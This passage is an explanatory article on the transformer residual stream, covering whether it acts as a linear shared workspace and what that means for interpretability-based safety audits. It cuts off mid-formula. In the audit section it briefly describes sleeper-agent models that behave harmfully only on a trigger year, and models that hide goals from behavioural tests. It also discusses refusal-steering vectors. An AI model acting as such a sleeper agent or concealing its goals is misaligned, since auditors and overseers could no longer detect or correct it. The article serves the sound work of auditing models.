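# Is the residual stream a shared linear workspace? The evidence and what it means for safety audits

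## The residual stream and the methods that decompose it

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a kind of neural network. The model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each token that could come next. It keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for every token position between input and output. Each stage of the network computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. Researchers call the running vector at a position the residual stream. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

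Because each stage only adds to the stream, researchers can write the stream as a sum and study what each term contributes. Much of the toolkit of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, relies on this. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) described the stream as a communication channel that all layers share. Auditors now use tools developed from that description to check models for hidden goals or deception, so the reliability of their findings depends partly on how accurate the description is.

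### One token's path through the model

When a model processes the input "The capital of France is", it first looks up each token in an embedding matrix $W_E$, which has one row for each entry in the vocabulary. The row for the last token, "is", becomes the starting value $x_0$ of that token's stream. Older models also add a vector that encodes the token's position. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that most modern models instead encode position later, inside attention.

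The stream then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer usually has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the normalized stream at every position by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ for that position. To update "is", the head takes the dot product of the query at "is" with the key at each position up to and including "is". The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values with those weights, and an output matrix $W_O$ maps the average back to the width of the stream:

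$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here $i$ is the position that receives the update, $j$ runs over the positions it can draw on, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of coordinates in a query or key, often 64 or 128. In the example, one head might put most of its weight on "France" and copy information about the country to the position of "is". The heads' outputs add up to the block's output, so an analyst can treat each head as a separate contributor.

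The feed-forward block, or MLP, handles each position on its own. In its classic form it computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\, \phi(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2 ,$$

where $h$ is the normalized stream and $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix $W_1$ maps the stream into a wider space, typically with four times as many coordinates, and $W_2$ maps the result back. Many recent models use a version with an extra gating step. Factual recall often happens in these blocks, according to the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, so a feed-forward block somewhere in the middle of the stack might be what adds "Paris" to the stream at "is".

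After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

### The update equation

Number the blocks from 0 to $N-1$, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. Every one of them performs the same operation on the stream:

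$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(\mathrm{norm}(x_l)).$$

$F_l$ stands for the block's own computation. (For an attention block, $F_l$ also depends on the normalized streams at earlier positions, which the equation leaves out for brevity.) In the usual vocabulary, a block reads by applying a matrix to the normalized stream and writes by adding a vector to the stream itself. Substituting the equation into itself, block after block, gives

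$$x_N = x_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{N-1} F_l(\mathrm{norm}(x_l)).$$

For GPT-3, this sum has 193 terms, one for the embedding and 192 for writes, and each has a weight of one. A block cannot delete an earlier write, but it can cancel one by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

The sum depends on where the normalization sits. In the equation above the model normalizes the input of each block but never the stream, a design that goes by the name of pre-norm. The original transformer used post-norm instead:

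$$x_{l+1} = \mathrm{norm}(x_l + F_l(x_l)).$$

There the model rescales the whole stream after every block. Each rescaling also changes what earlier blocks wrote, so the final stream is no longer a plain sum of the blocks' writes.

Engineers adopted pre-norm because it made training easier. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) showed that post-norm models start training with large gradients near the output, which make a high learning rate unstable. Engineers therefore had to start with a tiny learning rate and raise it slowly, a procedure called warm-up. On a German-to-English translation task, a post-norm model scored 8.45 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, without warm-up and about 34 with it. Pre-norm models trained well without warm-up. Pre-norm had become the standard by the time of *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), and the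 simple sum that interpretability researchers rely on was a by-product.

A newer arrangement, Peri-LN, normalizes each block's output as well as its input. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) gives its formula, which shows that the residual stream is still a sum. The model normalizes each block's output before adding it to the stream, so the second normalization only changes what the term $F_l$ contains.

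### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Two versions of the normalization step are in common use. The older one comes from *Layer Normalization* (2016). For a stream $x$ with $d$ coordinates it subtracts the mean of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + b, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-\mu)^2}.$$

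The vectors $g$ (the gain) and $b$ (the bias) are learned, and $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that the division does the useful work and the subtraction very little. Their RMSNorm keeps only the division:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}.$$

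"Root Mean Square Layer Normalization" reports experiments in which RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model. When the mean of the coordinates is zero, RMSNorm and LayerNorm divide by the same number.

Suppose the stream is (1, 2, 3, 6), with a gain of one and no bias. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, 3, and divides by 1.87, which gives roughly (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60). RMSNorm divides by 3.54 and gives roughly (0.28, 0.57, 0.85, 1.70). Doubling the stream to (2, 4, 6, 12) changes neither result. Normalization discards the stream's norm, meaning its length, and every RMSNorm output has length $\sqrt{d}$ before the gain is applied. Each block therefore receives a rescaled copy of the stream, and the scaling factor depends on everything in the stream at that point.

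Interpretability papers often omit the normalization step from their equations. Elhage and colleagues leave it out because, except for a variable scaling, it can be merged into the neighbouring weight matrices. The two 2026 surveys, by Zhang and colleagues and by Barez and colleagues, also omit it. This simplifies the equations, but they then leave out the variable scaling, which merging cannot remove.

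### Additivity and linearity

The stream is additive because at any depth it equals the embedding plus the sum of all earlier block outputs. The model would also be linear in the stream if the effect of making several changes to the stream at once always equalled the sum of their separate effects.

Additivity holds by construction for any pre-norm transformer and any input, and it describes a single completed run. Linearity concerns what would happen in a different run if someone altered the stream partway through, and it does not follow from additivity.

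Suppose a stream has a single coordinate, $x$, and one block, without normalization, that writes $\max(0, x-1)$. If the stream starts at 0, the block writes 0 and the result is 0. If the stream is raised by 1, the block still writes 0, so the result is 1. If it is raised by 1 twice, the block writes 1, so the result is 3. Each increase alone has an effect of 1, but the two together have an effect of 3, even though the result in every run is exactly the stream plus the write.

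*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note on the transformer architecture, makes the same point about real models. Suppose a researcher adds a vector $v$ to the stream just before block $q$, and write $x'_l$ for the stream in the altered run. Then the final stream is

$$x'_N = x_N + v + \sum_{l=q}^{N-1}\Big[F_l(\mathrm{norm}(x'_l)) - F_l(\mathrm{norm}(x_l))\Big].$$

Because updates to the stream are additive, the vector $v$ reaches the end intact. But every later block reads a different stream and may write something different, and the final sum includes those differences. An analyst can treat the model as linear for practical purposes if their total is small or close to a linear function of $v$, but not if it is large and irregular. The architecture does not determine which is the case. Elhage and colleagues wrote of the stream's "deeply linear structure", while the note treats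 only the additive updates as a property of the design and leaves the rest to experiment.

### Methods that rest on the sum

A safety audit examines a model for hidden goals, deception or other dangerous dispositions. Behavioural tests alone make a weak audit, since they cover only the inputs that someone thought to try. Barez and colleagues describe a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally in one context and follows a harmful policy in another. For example, it might behave normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and harmfully when the year is 2024. An auditor who never tries 2024 would see only the normal behaviour. Behavioural tests can also miss knowledge that a model has but does not reveal. If a hidden goal or hidden knowledge leaves a trace in the stream, a method that splits the stream into meaningful parts might find it without the right prompt. Most of this work uses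 five methods, which differ in how much they assume beyond the exact sum.

Direct logit attribution takes the sum most literally. It splits the score of one output token among the blocks that wrote to the stream. With RMSNorm as the final normalization, the logit of token $t$ is

$$\mathrm{logit}_t = \frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}(x_N)} \sum_{k} (g \odot u_t) \cdot w_k ,$$

where $u_t$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $t$ and the vectors $w_k$ are the embedding and all the writes. Each term is one contribution. An analyst can rank the blocks by how much they raised "Paris", or by how much they raised it relative to "London". For the run in question the arithmetic is exact. The interpretation assumes that $\mathrm{RMS}(x_N)$ behaves like a constant, although every write helps to determine it. It also counts only the direct route to the output: a head that supplies "France" to a later feed-forward block,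 which then writes "Paris", gets no credit for the block's work.

The logit lens applies the final normalization and the output matrix to the stream at an intermediate depth:

$$\mathrm{logits}_l = W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(x_l).$$

The result is a ranking of vocabulary tokens at each depth. A researcher might see "Paris" enter the top twenty halfway through the model and reach first place near the end. Since $x_N$ is $x_l$ plus the later writes, the lens shows what the model would output if all the later blocks wrote nothing. Treating the ranking as a readout of the model's state at that depth assumes that the intermediate stream already has the format that the output matrix decodes. Barez and colleagues consider this assumption the method's critical weakness. Two later methods apply a correction for each layer. The tuned lens trains an affine map (a matrix plus an offset) so that the readout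 matches the model's final prediction. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, computes $W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l x_l)$, where the matrix $J_l$ is the average first-order effect of the stream at layer $l$ on the final stream.

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from the stream, such as whether a statement is true:

$$\hat{y} = f(W x_l + b).$$

Researchers fit $W$ and $b$ on labelled examples, and $f$ converts the raw score into a prediction. For a yes-or-no property, $W$ is a single direction, and the probe measures how far the stream extends along it. The method assumes that the property corresponds to such a direction, and that the direction stays the same on inputs unlike the training examples. It assumes nothing about the later blocks, so it also gives no evidence about them. A probe can therefore succeed on information that the model never uses. Researchers can check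 a probe by training a second one on random labels. If the second does nearly as well, the first probe's accuracy comes more from the classifier's flexibility than from the stream. They can also remove the probe's direction from the stream and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Steering turns a direction into an intervention. A common recipe takes the average stream over examples of one behaviour, subtracts the average over examples of another, and adds a multiple of the difference during a run:

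$$v = \mathbb{E}[x_l \mid \text{A}] - \mathbb{E}[x_l \mid \text{B}], \qquad \tilde{x}_l = x_l + \alpha v .$$

With refused requests as A and answered ones as B, $v$ is a refusal vector, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to push towards or away from refusal. Of the five methods, steering relies most explicitly on linearity. It assumes that the same vector has much the same effect regardless of what else is in the stream, and that the effect grows with $\alpha$ in a regular way. A steering experiment tests this assumption directly for the behaviour it measures, which a probe's accuracy cannot do. Even a successful experiment doesn't establish the mechanism, because the added vector may disturb several computations at once.

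Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, require no labels. An SAE is a small network that rebuilds the stream from a large dictionary of learned directions $d_i$, using only a few of them at a time:

$$z = \phi(W_{\text{in}}\, x_l + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{x}_l = \sum_i z_i\, d_i .$$

Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients:

$$\lVert x_l - \hat{x}_l \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| .$$

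The penalty drives most coefficients to zero. The directions usually have a fixed length, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions to match. The dictionary holds several times as many directions as the stream has dimensions, because researchers hypothesize that models store more concepts than they have dimensions. Researchers call each direction a feature and guess its meaning from the texts on which its coefficient is highest. SAEs appeal to auditors because a feature for something like deception could turn up without anyone having looked for it.

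In the update equation, the blocks' writes add up to the stream exactly, but a single write may not have a meaning. An SAE instead approximates the stream as a sum of features that are supposed to have meanings. These features are useful only if the model represents concepts as fixed directions that combine by addition, which is the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues treat this hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings and fails in others. A common test of an SAE replaces the stream with the reconstruction $\hat{x}_l$ in the middle of a run and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token.

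## The case for a shared linear channel

Transformer blocks read from and write to the residual stream through matrices, and the stream itself computes nothing. Elhage and colleagues concluded that any block can pass information to any later block through the stream, and that an analyst can measure such a connection from the weights alone. They considered this linear structure very unusual among neural networks. Even residual networks, the most similar networks in wide use, apply nonlinear functions to their stream or whenever a layer reads from it. In their 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues still describe the stream as a shared memory that holds linear combinations of what earlier components wrote.

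### Virtual weights

Suppose block A comes before block B. A turns its internal activations $a$ into the write $W_{\text{write}}\,a$, and B multiplies the stream by $W_{\text{read}}$. The part of B's input that comes directly from A is then

$$W_{\text{read}}\,(W_{\text{write}}\,a) = (W_{\text{read}} W_{\text{write}})\,a .$$

Elhage and colleagues call the product $W_{\text{read}} W_{\text{write}}$ virtual weights. The model never stores this matrix, but B responds to A as if the matrix connected their neurons, even when they are dozens of layers apart.

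For a small example, let the stream have three coordinates and each block two neurons:

$$W_{\text{write}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{read}} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{read}} W_{\text{write}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If A's neurons have activations 5 and 1, A writes (5, 1, 10). B's first neuron receives 3·5 − 10 = 5 and its second receives 2·1 + 10 = 12. The virtual weights give the same inputs directly from A's activations: 1·5 + 0·1 = 5 and 2·5 + 2·1 = 12. If the embedding had also added (1, 1, 1) to the stream, B's neurons would receive 2 and 3 more, regardless of A's output. The zero in the virtual weights means that A's second neuron has no direct connection to B's first, because it writes along a coordinate that B's first neuron does not read.

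Normalization would divide all these inputs by a common factor. The calculation also stops at B's input, which B then processes nonlinearly, and it leaves out information from A that may reach B through the blocks between them.

Elhage and colleagues used such products to find a mechanism in a model with two layers of attention and no feed-forward blocks. They scored each pair of heads by

$$\frac{\lVert W_2 W_1 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_2 \rVert_F \, \lVert W_1 \rVert_F},$$

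where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the heads' combined matrices and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. (For the matrices in the example the score is 0.32.) They then subtracted the score they would expect from random matrices of the same shape. One first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token, stood out for its connection to several second-layer heads. The first-layer head writes each token's predecessor into the stream, and the second-layer heads use that to find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy whatever came next. These "induction heads" behaved as predicted even on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of ordinary language is no help. A bug had distorted the original scores. The corrected ones keep this connection, but they also show that two of the induction heads rely on a further head that attends to the last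 several tokens.

This is good evidence that virtual weights can reveal real mechanisms, though in a very small model. Elhage and colleagues had much less success with feed-forward blocks, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

### Subspaces and bandwidth

An attention head writes to only a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of thousands. Two heads can therefore use separate subspaces (sets of directions) and never affect each other. A write stays in its subspace until a later block cancels it. Elhage and colleagues found that in large models the embedding and unembedding matrices mostly occupy a small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free for intermediate results.

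Even so, the stream is crowded. With the usual four neurons per stream dimension in each feed-forward block, the layers before layer 25 of a 50-layer model have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the layers after it, so the neurons cannot all have their own directions. Cancelling earlier writes would free up room, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in the weights. Some neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, so they write the negative of what they detect. Some attention heads attend mainly to the current token and have a similar reversing effect. These neurons and heads may be deleting information, perhaps only under certain conditions.

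"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" is wary of studying the residual stream directly. It expects the stream to be unusually hard to interpret, because at any depth it mixes messages between many senders and receivers, and it prefers to separate those messages with virtual weights. Probes, SAEs and the logit lens all work on the mixture, so an auditor who cites the paper's shared-channel picture to support these tools is relying on a source that was cautious about this kind of direct reading.

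### How exactly the sum holds

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, a study of how small language models represent whether a statement is true, Vicidomini (2026) tested the sum numerically. Vicidomini added the vectors that a layer's attention and feed-forward blocks write and compared the total with the actual change in the stream. In 32-bit arithmetic (float32), the median relative error was between 0.65 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, which is what rounding alone would produce in a format that keeps about seven significant digits. Vicidomini used the median because the relative error becomes very large when a layer barely changes the stream, since the divisor is then close to zero.

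The same test fails in lower precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 100 are 0.5 apart. If a coordinate is 100 and a block adds 0.2, the result rounds back to 100, so subtracting the old value from the new one gives 0 instead of 0.2. Vicidomini calls such failures spurious because they come from subtracting large, nearly equal numbers, not from the architecture. An auditor who runs a model in 16-bit arithmetic can still expect small writes to be missing from the recorded stream. Gemma 2 normalizes block outputs before adding them to the stream, as Peri-LN does, so the vector to record is the normalized output.

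Because the residual stream is the sum of the blocks' outputs, Vicidomini could compare their contributions at the layer where truth was easiest to read. Vicidomini fitted a separate direction to each block's output and to the whole stream, then measured AUC, the probability that a true statement scores higher than a false one. In Gemma 2 2B, the AUC was 0.895 for the attention block, 0.815 for the feed-forward block and 0.776 for the whole stream. Attention came first in all fourteen models, but in four of them its lead over the feed-forward block was below 0.03, Vicidomini's minimum for counting a difference as real. A probe on the whole stream can evidently miss part of a signal that is clearer in a single block's output.

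### A workspace or a pipeline?

The exact sum is compatible with very different uses of the stream. The layers might form a pipeline, with each mainly processing what the previous one wrote. Or they might leave results in the stream for any later layer to use, which is closer to a shared workspace. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) compared neighbouring layers in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B to see which description fits better.

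They computed each layer's Jacobian, the matrix that gives the effect of a very small change in the stream before the layer on the stream after it. Because a layer adds to the stream, its Jacobian has the form

$$J_l = I + R_l .$$

The identity matrix $I$ passes the change through unaltered, and the remainder $R_l$ is the layer's response to that change. The inputs were the final tokens of 1,000 text samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For OLMo, the analysis was repeated before training, after 471,000 training steps and after 1.41 million.

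In Llama, the ratio $\lVert R_l\rVert_F / \lVert J_l\rVert_F$ fell from 0.963 to 0.518 with depth, so early layers substantially change the signal passing through them.

To compare neighbours, Fernando and Guitchounts took the 64 directions in which a layer's output responds most strongly, $U_l$, and the 64 input directions to which the next layer is most sensitive, $V_{l+1}$. Their alignment is

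$$\frac{\lVert U_l^\top V_{l+1} \rVert_F^2}{64},$$

which equals 1 if the two sets span the same subspace. For random subspaces it is about 64 divided by the width of the stream. The averages over layers were close to that chance level in most cases:

| Model | Chance level | Full Jacobian | Remainder only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
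| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.060 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.025 | 0.016 | slightly raised in late layers |

The exception is trained OLMo, whose remainders reached an alignment of 0.09 to 0.15 in layers 6 to 14, up to about nine times chance. This peak is absent before training, so OLMo learned some coordination between neighbouring layers, but Llama shows nothing similar. Nobody yet knows whether OLMo's architecture or its training explains the difference. Because even 0.15 is low on a scale that runs to 1, Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the stream works mainly as a shared workspace.

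The result is stronger evidence against a pipeline than for a workspace, because an untrained network, whose layers have nothing useful to share, also scores at chance. The method ran each token through the layer alone, so attention had no other positions to draw on. The alignment analysis averaged the Jacobians over samples and kept only the 64 strongest directions, so it would miss a connection that matters on only a few inputs or uses a weaker direction.

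*Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence that layers use common directions. It studied the remainders of more than 30 models and found that different layers tend to share their strongest input directions and their strongest output directions. This coupling was absent in untrained models and grew during the training of two Pythia models, most of all between adjacent layers. Across models, average coupling correlated with benchmark scores (R² = 0.8) more closely than parameter count or depth did, though this correlation cannot show that coupling causes good performance.

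The two studies mostly measure different things, so this result need not contradict the near-chance alignment. For example, suppose two successive layers both read from direction 1 and write to direction 2. They are perfectly coupled in the sense of Aubry and colleagues, because their inputs match and their outputs match. But the second layer doesn't read what the first just wrote, so their alignment in the sense of Fernando and Guitchounts is zero.

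Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied the Jacobians of all layers together to track how a small change at the bottom of the model affects the top. In Llama, the product had an effective rank of about 7, meaning that roughly 7 of 4,096 directions accounted for most of the effect on the final stream. In OLMo, training lowered the effective rank from about 326 to about 42. A low effective rank can mean that the other directions disappear, or that the model amplifies a few directions so much that the rest are negligible by comparison. Either way, two early writes of equal size can differ enormously in their later effect, and the exact sum doesn't show this difference.

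### Directions that many components use

If the stream is a shared workspace, many components should be able to access some of its contents at once. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) using the J-lens. At each layer, the J-lens assigns every vocabulary token a direction in the stream, based on that direction's average effect on the model's present and later output. The researchers tested whether the model's weights favour these J-lens vectors over other directions.

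They first measured gain by feeding 2,000 unit vectors of each type into the next layer's feed-forward block and comparing the length of the output with that for random directions. The gain for J-lens vectors was about 1 in the first third of the model, rose to roughly 10 in the middle layers, and fell again near the end. For the directions in which single neurons write, it stayed near 1 throughout.

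A second measurement tested how widely neurons' weights align with J-lens vectors. For each neuron, Gurnee and colleagues found the closest match to its input weights among equal numbers of J-lens vectors and neuron directions from adjacent layers. Chance would make J-lens vectors the best match 50% of the time. They were the best match for about 15% of neurons in early layers and 60–65% in the middle ones. The researchers also sorted SAE features into six equal groups by how sharply the J-lens ties each feature to a few tokens. At the peak, the most sharply tied group supplied the best match for 42% of neurons and the least sharply tied group for 6%. The neurons' output weights showed the same ordering, with the strongest effect in later layers.

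Attention showed a similar bias toward J-lens vectors. Some heads carried them between positions with high gain and little distortion. No comparably distinct set of heads did so for the control directions, which included a rotated copy of the J-lens vectors that kept all the angles between them. The researchers then switched off the top 1% of the heads that carried J-lens vectors this way. In the worst-affected layers, 67% of the J-lens's top 25 tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. But the rate at which the model reported a concept planted in the stream fell from 0.54 to 0.09. Switching off random heads did not lower this rate.

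Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a broadcast format. When a block writes a concept in this format, many later components can read it, and attention can carry it to other positions. The model therefore does not need a separate code for each pair of sending and receiving components. This kind of shared channel is the most useful to auditors, because one readout per layer could reveal information that much of the model is using.

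The J-lens method itself explains some of the preference. It selects directions that have a large average effect on the final stream, and part of that effect passes through the next feed-forward blocks, so some extra gain there is expected. The output weights of earlier neurons are harder to explain this way, because the J-lens at a given layer depends only on later layers. Gurnee and colleagues call gain an approximate measure, since a block's response to a direction can depend on what else is in the stream. The format also covers only a small part of the stream. Sparse combinations of J-lens vectors never explained more than 10% of its variance beyond what random directions explained.

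### From small changes to large ones

A Jacobian describes only the effects of very small changes, but steering and ablation (removing a whole direction or component) can make large ones. Weak coupling between neighbouring layers therefore does not show that the effects of large interventions add up. For example, the block that writes $\max(0, x-1)$ responded to two increases together but to neither alone. At $x = 0$ its Jacobian is exactly the identity, so a local test there would find no response.

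Switching off heads is a large intervention, but Gurnee and colleagues used it to measure whether a behaviour depended on a group of heads, not whether separate effects add.

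## The case that adding vectors does not make the model linear

Researchers who make large changes to the stream often justify their methods by its additive design. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the additive updates justify a linear decomposition of the model's final output. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), a paper on making models refuse harmful requests, makes the stronger claim that any signal a component writes persists and reaches every later layer. The computer scientist John Hewitt argues against such inferences in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*.

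### Hewitt's argument

Hewitt asks what the residual stream is supposed to be linear with respect to. The architecture makes it linear only with respect to what each block adds to it, and each addition has a weight of one.

When an analyst adds a vector $v$ partway through a run, the model's weights stay the same, but the later writes change nonlinearly. This is because feed-forward blocks and normalization are nonlinear, and because attention draws on other positions. Hewitt considers feed-forward blocks and normalization the main causes. For a given prompt, the total change is a function of $v$, but that function includes all the remaining blocks and differs from prompt to prompt.

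Hewitt then points out that a network without residual connections is linear in the same sense, because its final state is also a weighted sum of its block outputs, with a weight of 1 on the last block and 0 on all the others. If the sum makes transformers "deeply linear", it does the same for every layered network, yet nobody would conclude from it that steering should work in a network without residual connections.

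This shows that additivity does not imply linearity, but the comparison leaves out a difference. In a transformer, $v$ itself appears in the final sum, so if the later blocks' outputs change only slightly, the stream changes by roughly $v$. Without residual connections, $v$ can affect the output only through the next block's computation. Additivity therefore makes an approximately linear response easier to achieve but does not guarantee one. Hewitt similarly suspects that residual connections make it easier for training to find functions that use the additive flow of information. *Ghosts of Softmax* (2026) offers some indirect support. It finds that residual connections keep a network's logits closer to linear when its weights change, although changing weights is not the same as editing the stream.

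The argument affects some methods more than others. Direct logit attribution divides up the output of one completed run, so its arithmetic still holds. A probe's accuracy at predicting truth from the stream on new examples also stands, whatever the later blocks compute. Steering, SAE interventions and the logit lens, however, lose their supposed justification from the architecture. Hewitt accepts that they sometimes work and wants researchers to judge them by their results, for example by whether steering beats prompting. Hewitt grants exact linearity only at the end of the model, where the log-odds between two tokens are a linear function of the final state (after the last normalization).

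### Linear reads and writes

Hewitt rejects both parts of a possible defense of the shared channel, that each block at least reads linearly and writes linearly. A feed-forward block first multiplies its input by a matrix, but a function that starts with a linear step can still be highly nonlinear. The matrix would restrict what the block can respond to if it ignored some directions, but a feed-forward matrix can cover every dimension of the stream and so ignore none.

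That answer is good for whole feed-forward blocks but weaker for attention heads. In a model with a 4,096-dimensional stream and 128-dimensional heads, a head's query, key and value matrices together read at most 384 dimensions at any position. Information in the other directions can affect the head only by changing the normalization factor. A single neuron is even more restricted because it receives only one weighted sum of the stream's coordinates. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gives an example. After two attention heads act, the stream in its model is a sum of eight embedding terms, and each head's output matrix has placed what it copied in a separate subspace. A third head can pick out any of the eight terms by reading the right subspace. An auditor can therefore use linear reads to learn which information a head could use, but not what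 the head does with it.

Hewitt's answer about writes depends on an unusual formula for the feed-forward block, $\mathrm{Norm}(W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x))$, which puts the normalization last. Hewitt concludes from it that the block's contribution is not even linear in its neurons' activations. In the standard pre-norm design, the normalization comes before $W_1$. Each neuron then adds a fixed column of $W_2$ multiplied by its activation, so the write is exactly linear in the activations. *Weight Patching* (2026) uses this fact to treat single neurons and heads as separate units that write to the stream. Hewitt's formula does fit models that normalize block outputs, such as Gemma 2. In either design, the activations depend nonlinearly on the stream, so Hewitt's main argument still holds.

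### What happens as the added vector grows

Experiments can measure how far a real model departs from linearity. If the response were linear, doubling a change would double its effect.

In an early test on GPT-2 small, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024, *Interim research report*) took the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token of ten-token web texts, and rotated it in random directions without changing its norm. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from random vectors with a realistic mean and covariance, the predictions changed immediately. Real streams therefore seem to sit on plateaus where small changes have little effect. The experiment also suggested that rotating towards another real stream changes the predictions at smaller angles than rotating in a random direction, but Heimersheim lost confidence in this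 result after *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced a better random baseline.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the residual streams of two prompts, $A$ and $B$, in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They replaced the stream after the first layer with $A + \alpha(B - A)$, using 50 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final stream moved. For pairs such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in" instead of "very", the final stream stayed almost still, jumped somewhere near the middle, and then stayed almost still again. For pairs with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the distance grew almost linearly with $\alpha$ in the smallest Qwen2 model.

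Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump became sharper with model size and with training. Models with random weights responded almost linearly. They contain the same nonlinear blocks as trained models, so training must produce the jumps. This supports Hewitt's refusal to infer linearity from the architecture, but strong nonlinearity can't be inferred from it either. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, with Gemma as an exception.

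In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the cause of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. The plateaus became gradually flatter and their edges sharper from layer to layer. When they held the outputs of the feed-forward blocks constant along the path from one prompt to the other, the plateaus disappeared. Holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. A version of the model without LayerNorm had almost the same plateaus, so normalization does not seem necessary for them. But that version was made by fine-tuning an ordinary GPT-2 to work without LayerNorm, and its feed-forward blocks may have learned to do part of what LayerNorm did.

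A newer study tested how two changes combine. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated the stream at layer 2 towards one direction, another, or a mixture of both, and recorded how large the change had to be before the response near the end of the model passed a threshold. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the sizes needed along each direction alone. For a mixture containing amounts $a$ and $b$ of the two directions, they fitted the exponent $p$ in

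$$\left(\frac{a}{s_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{b}{s_2}\right)^p = 1 .$$

A linear response gives $p = 2$ if the two directions have perpendicular effects. In Gemma 2 9B, random directions gave a mean of 2.03. Directions for concepts such as gender or wealth, each computed as a difference between average streams, gave 2.42 (median 2.30), and SAE features gave 2.28. Concept directions also gave values above 2 in five other models. This means the model is more sensitive to these directions than to blends of them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret this as a sign that models suppress interference between features, but they acknowledge that the plateaus may have another cause, such as a general robustness acquired in training.

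The effect is consistent but small. At $p = 2.3$, an even mixture of two equally strong directions has to be only about 5% larger than either direction alone to cross the threshold. A linear model would therefore be badly wrong about whether a small change has any effect, but only slightly wrong about how two larger changes combine to cross the threshold.

For very strong steering, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved what must happen in a pre-norm model. If an analyst adds $\alpha v$ to the stream at every position of the prompt, the logits are

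$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\big(x_l + \alpha v + R(\alpha)\big),$$

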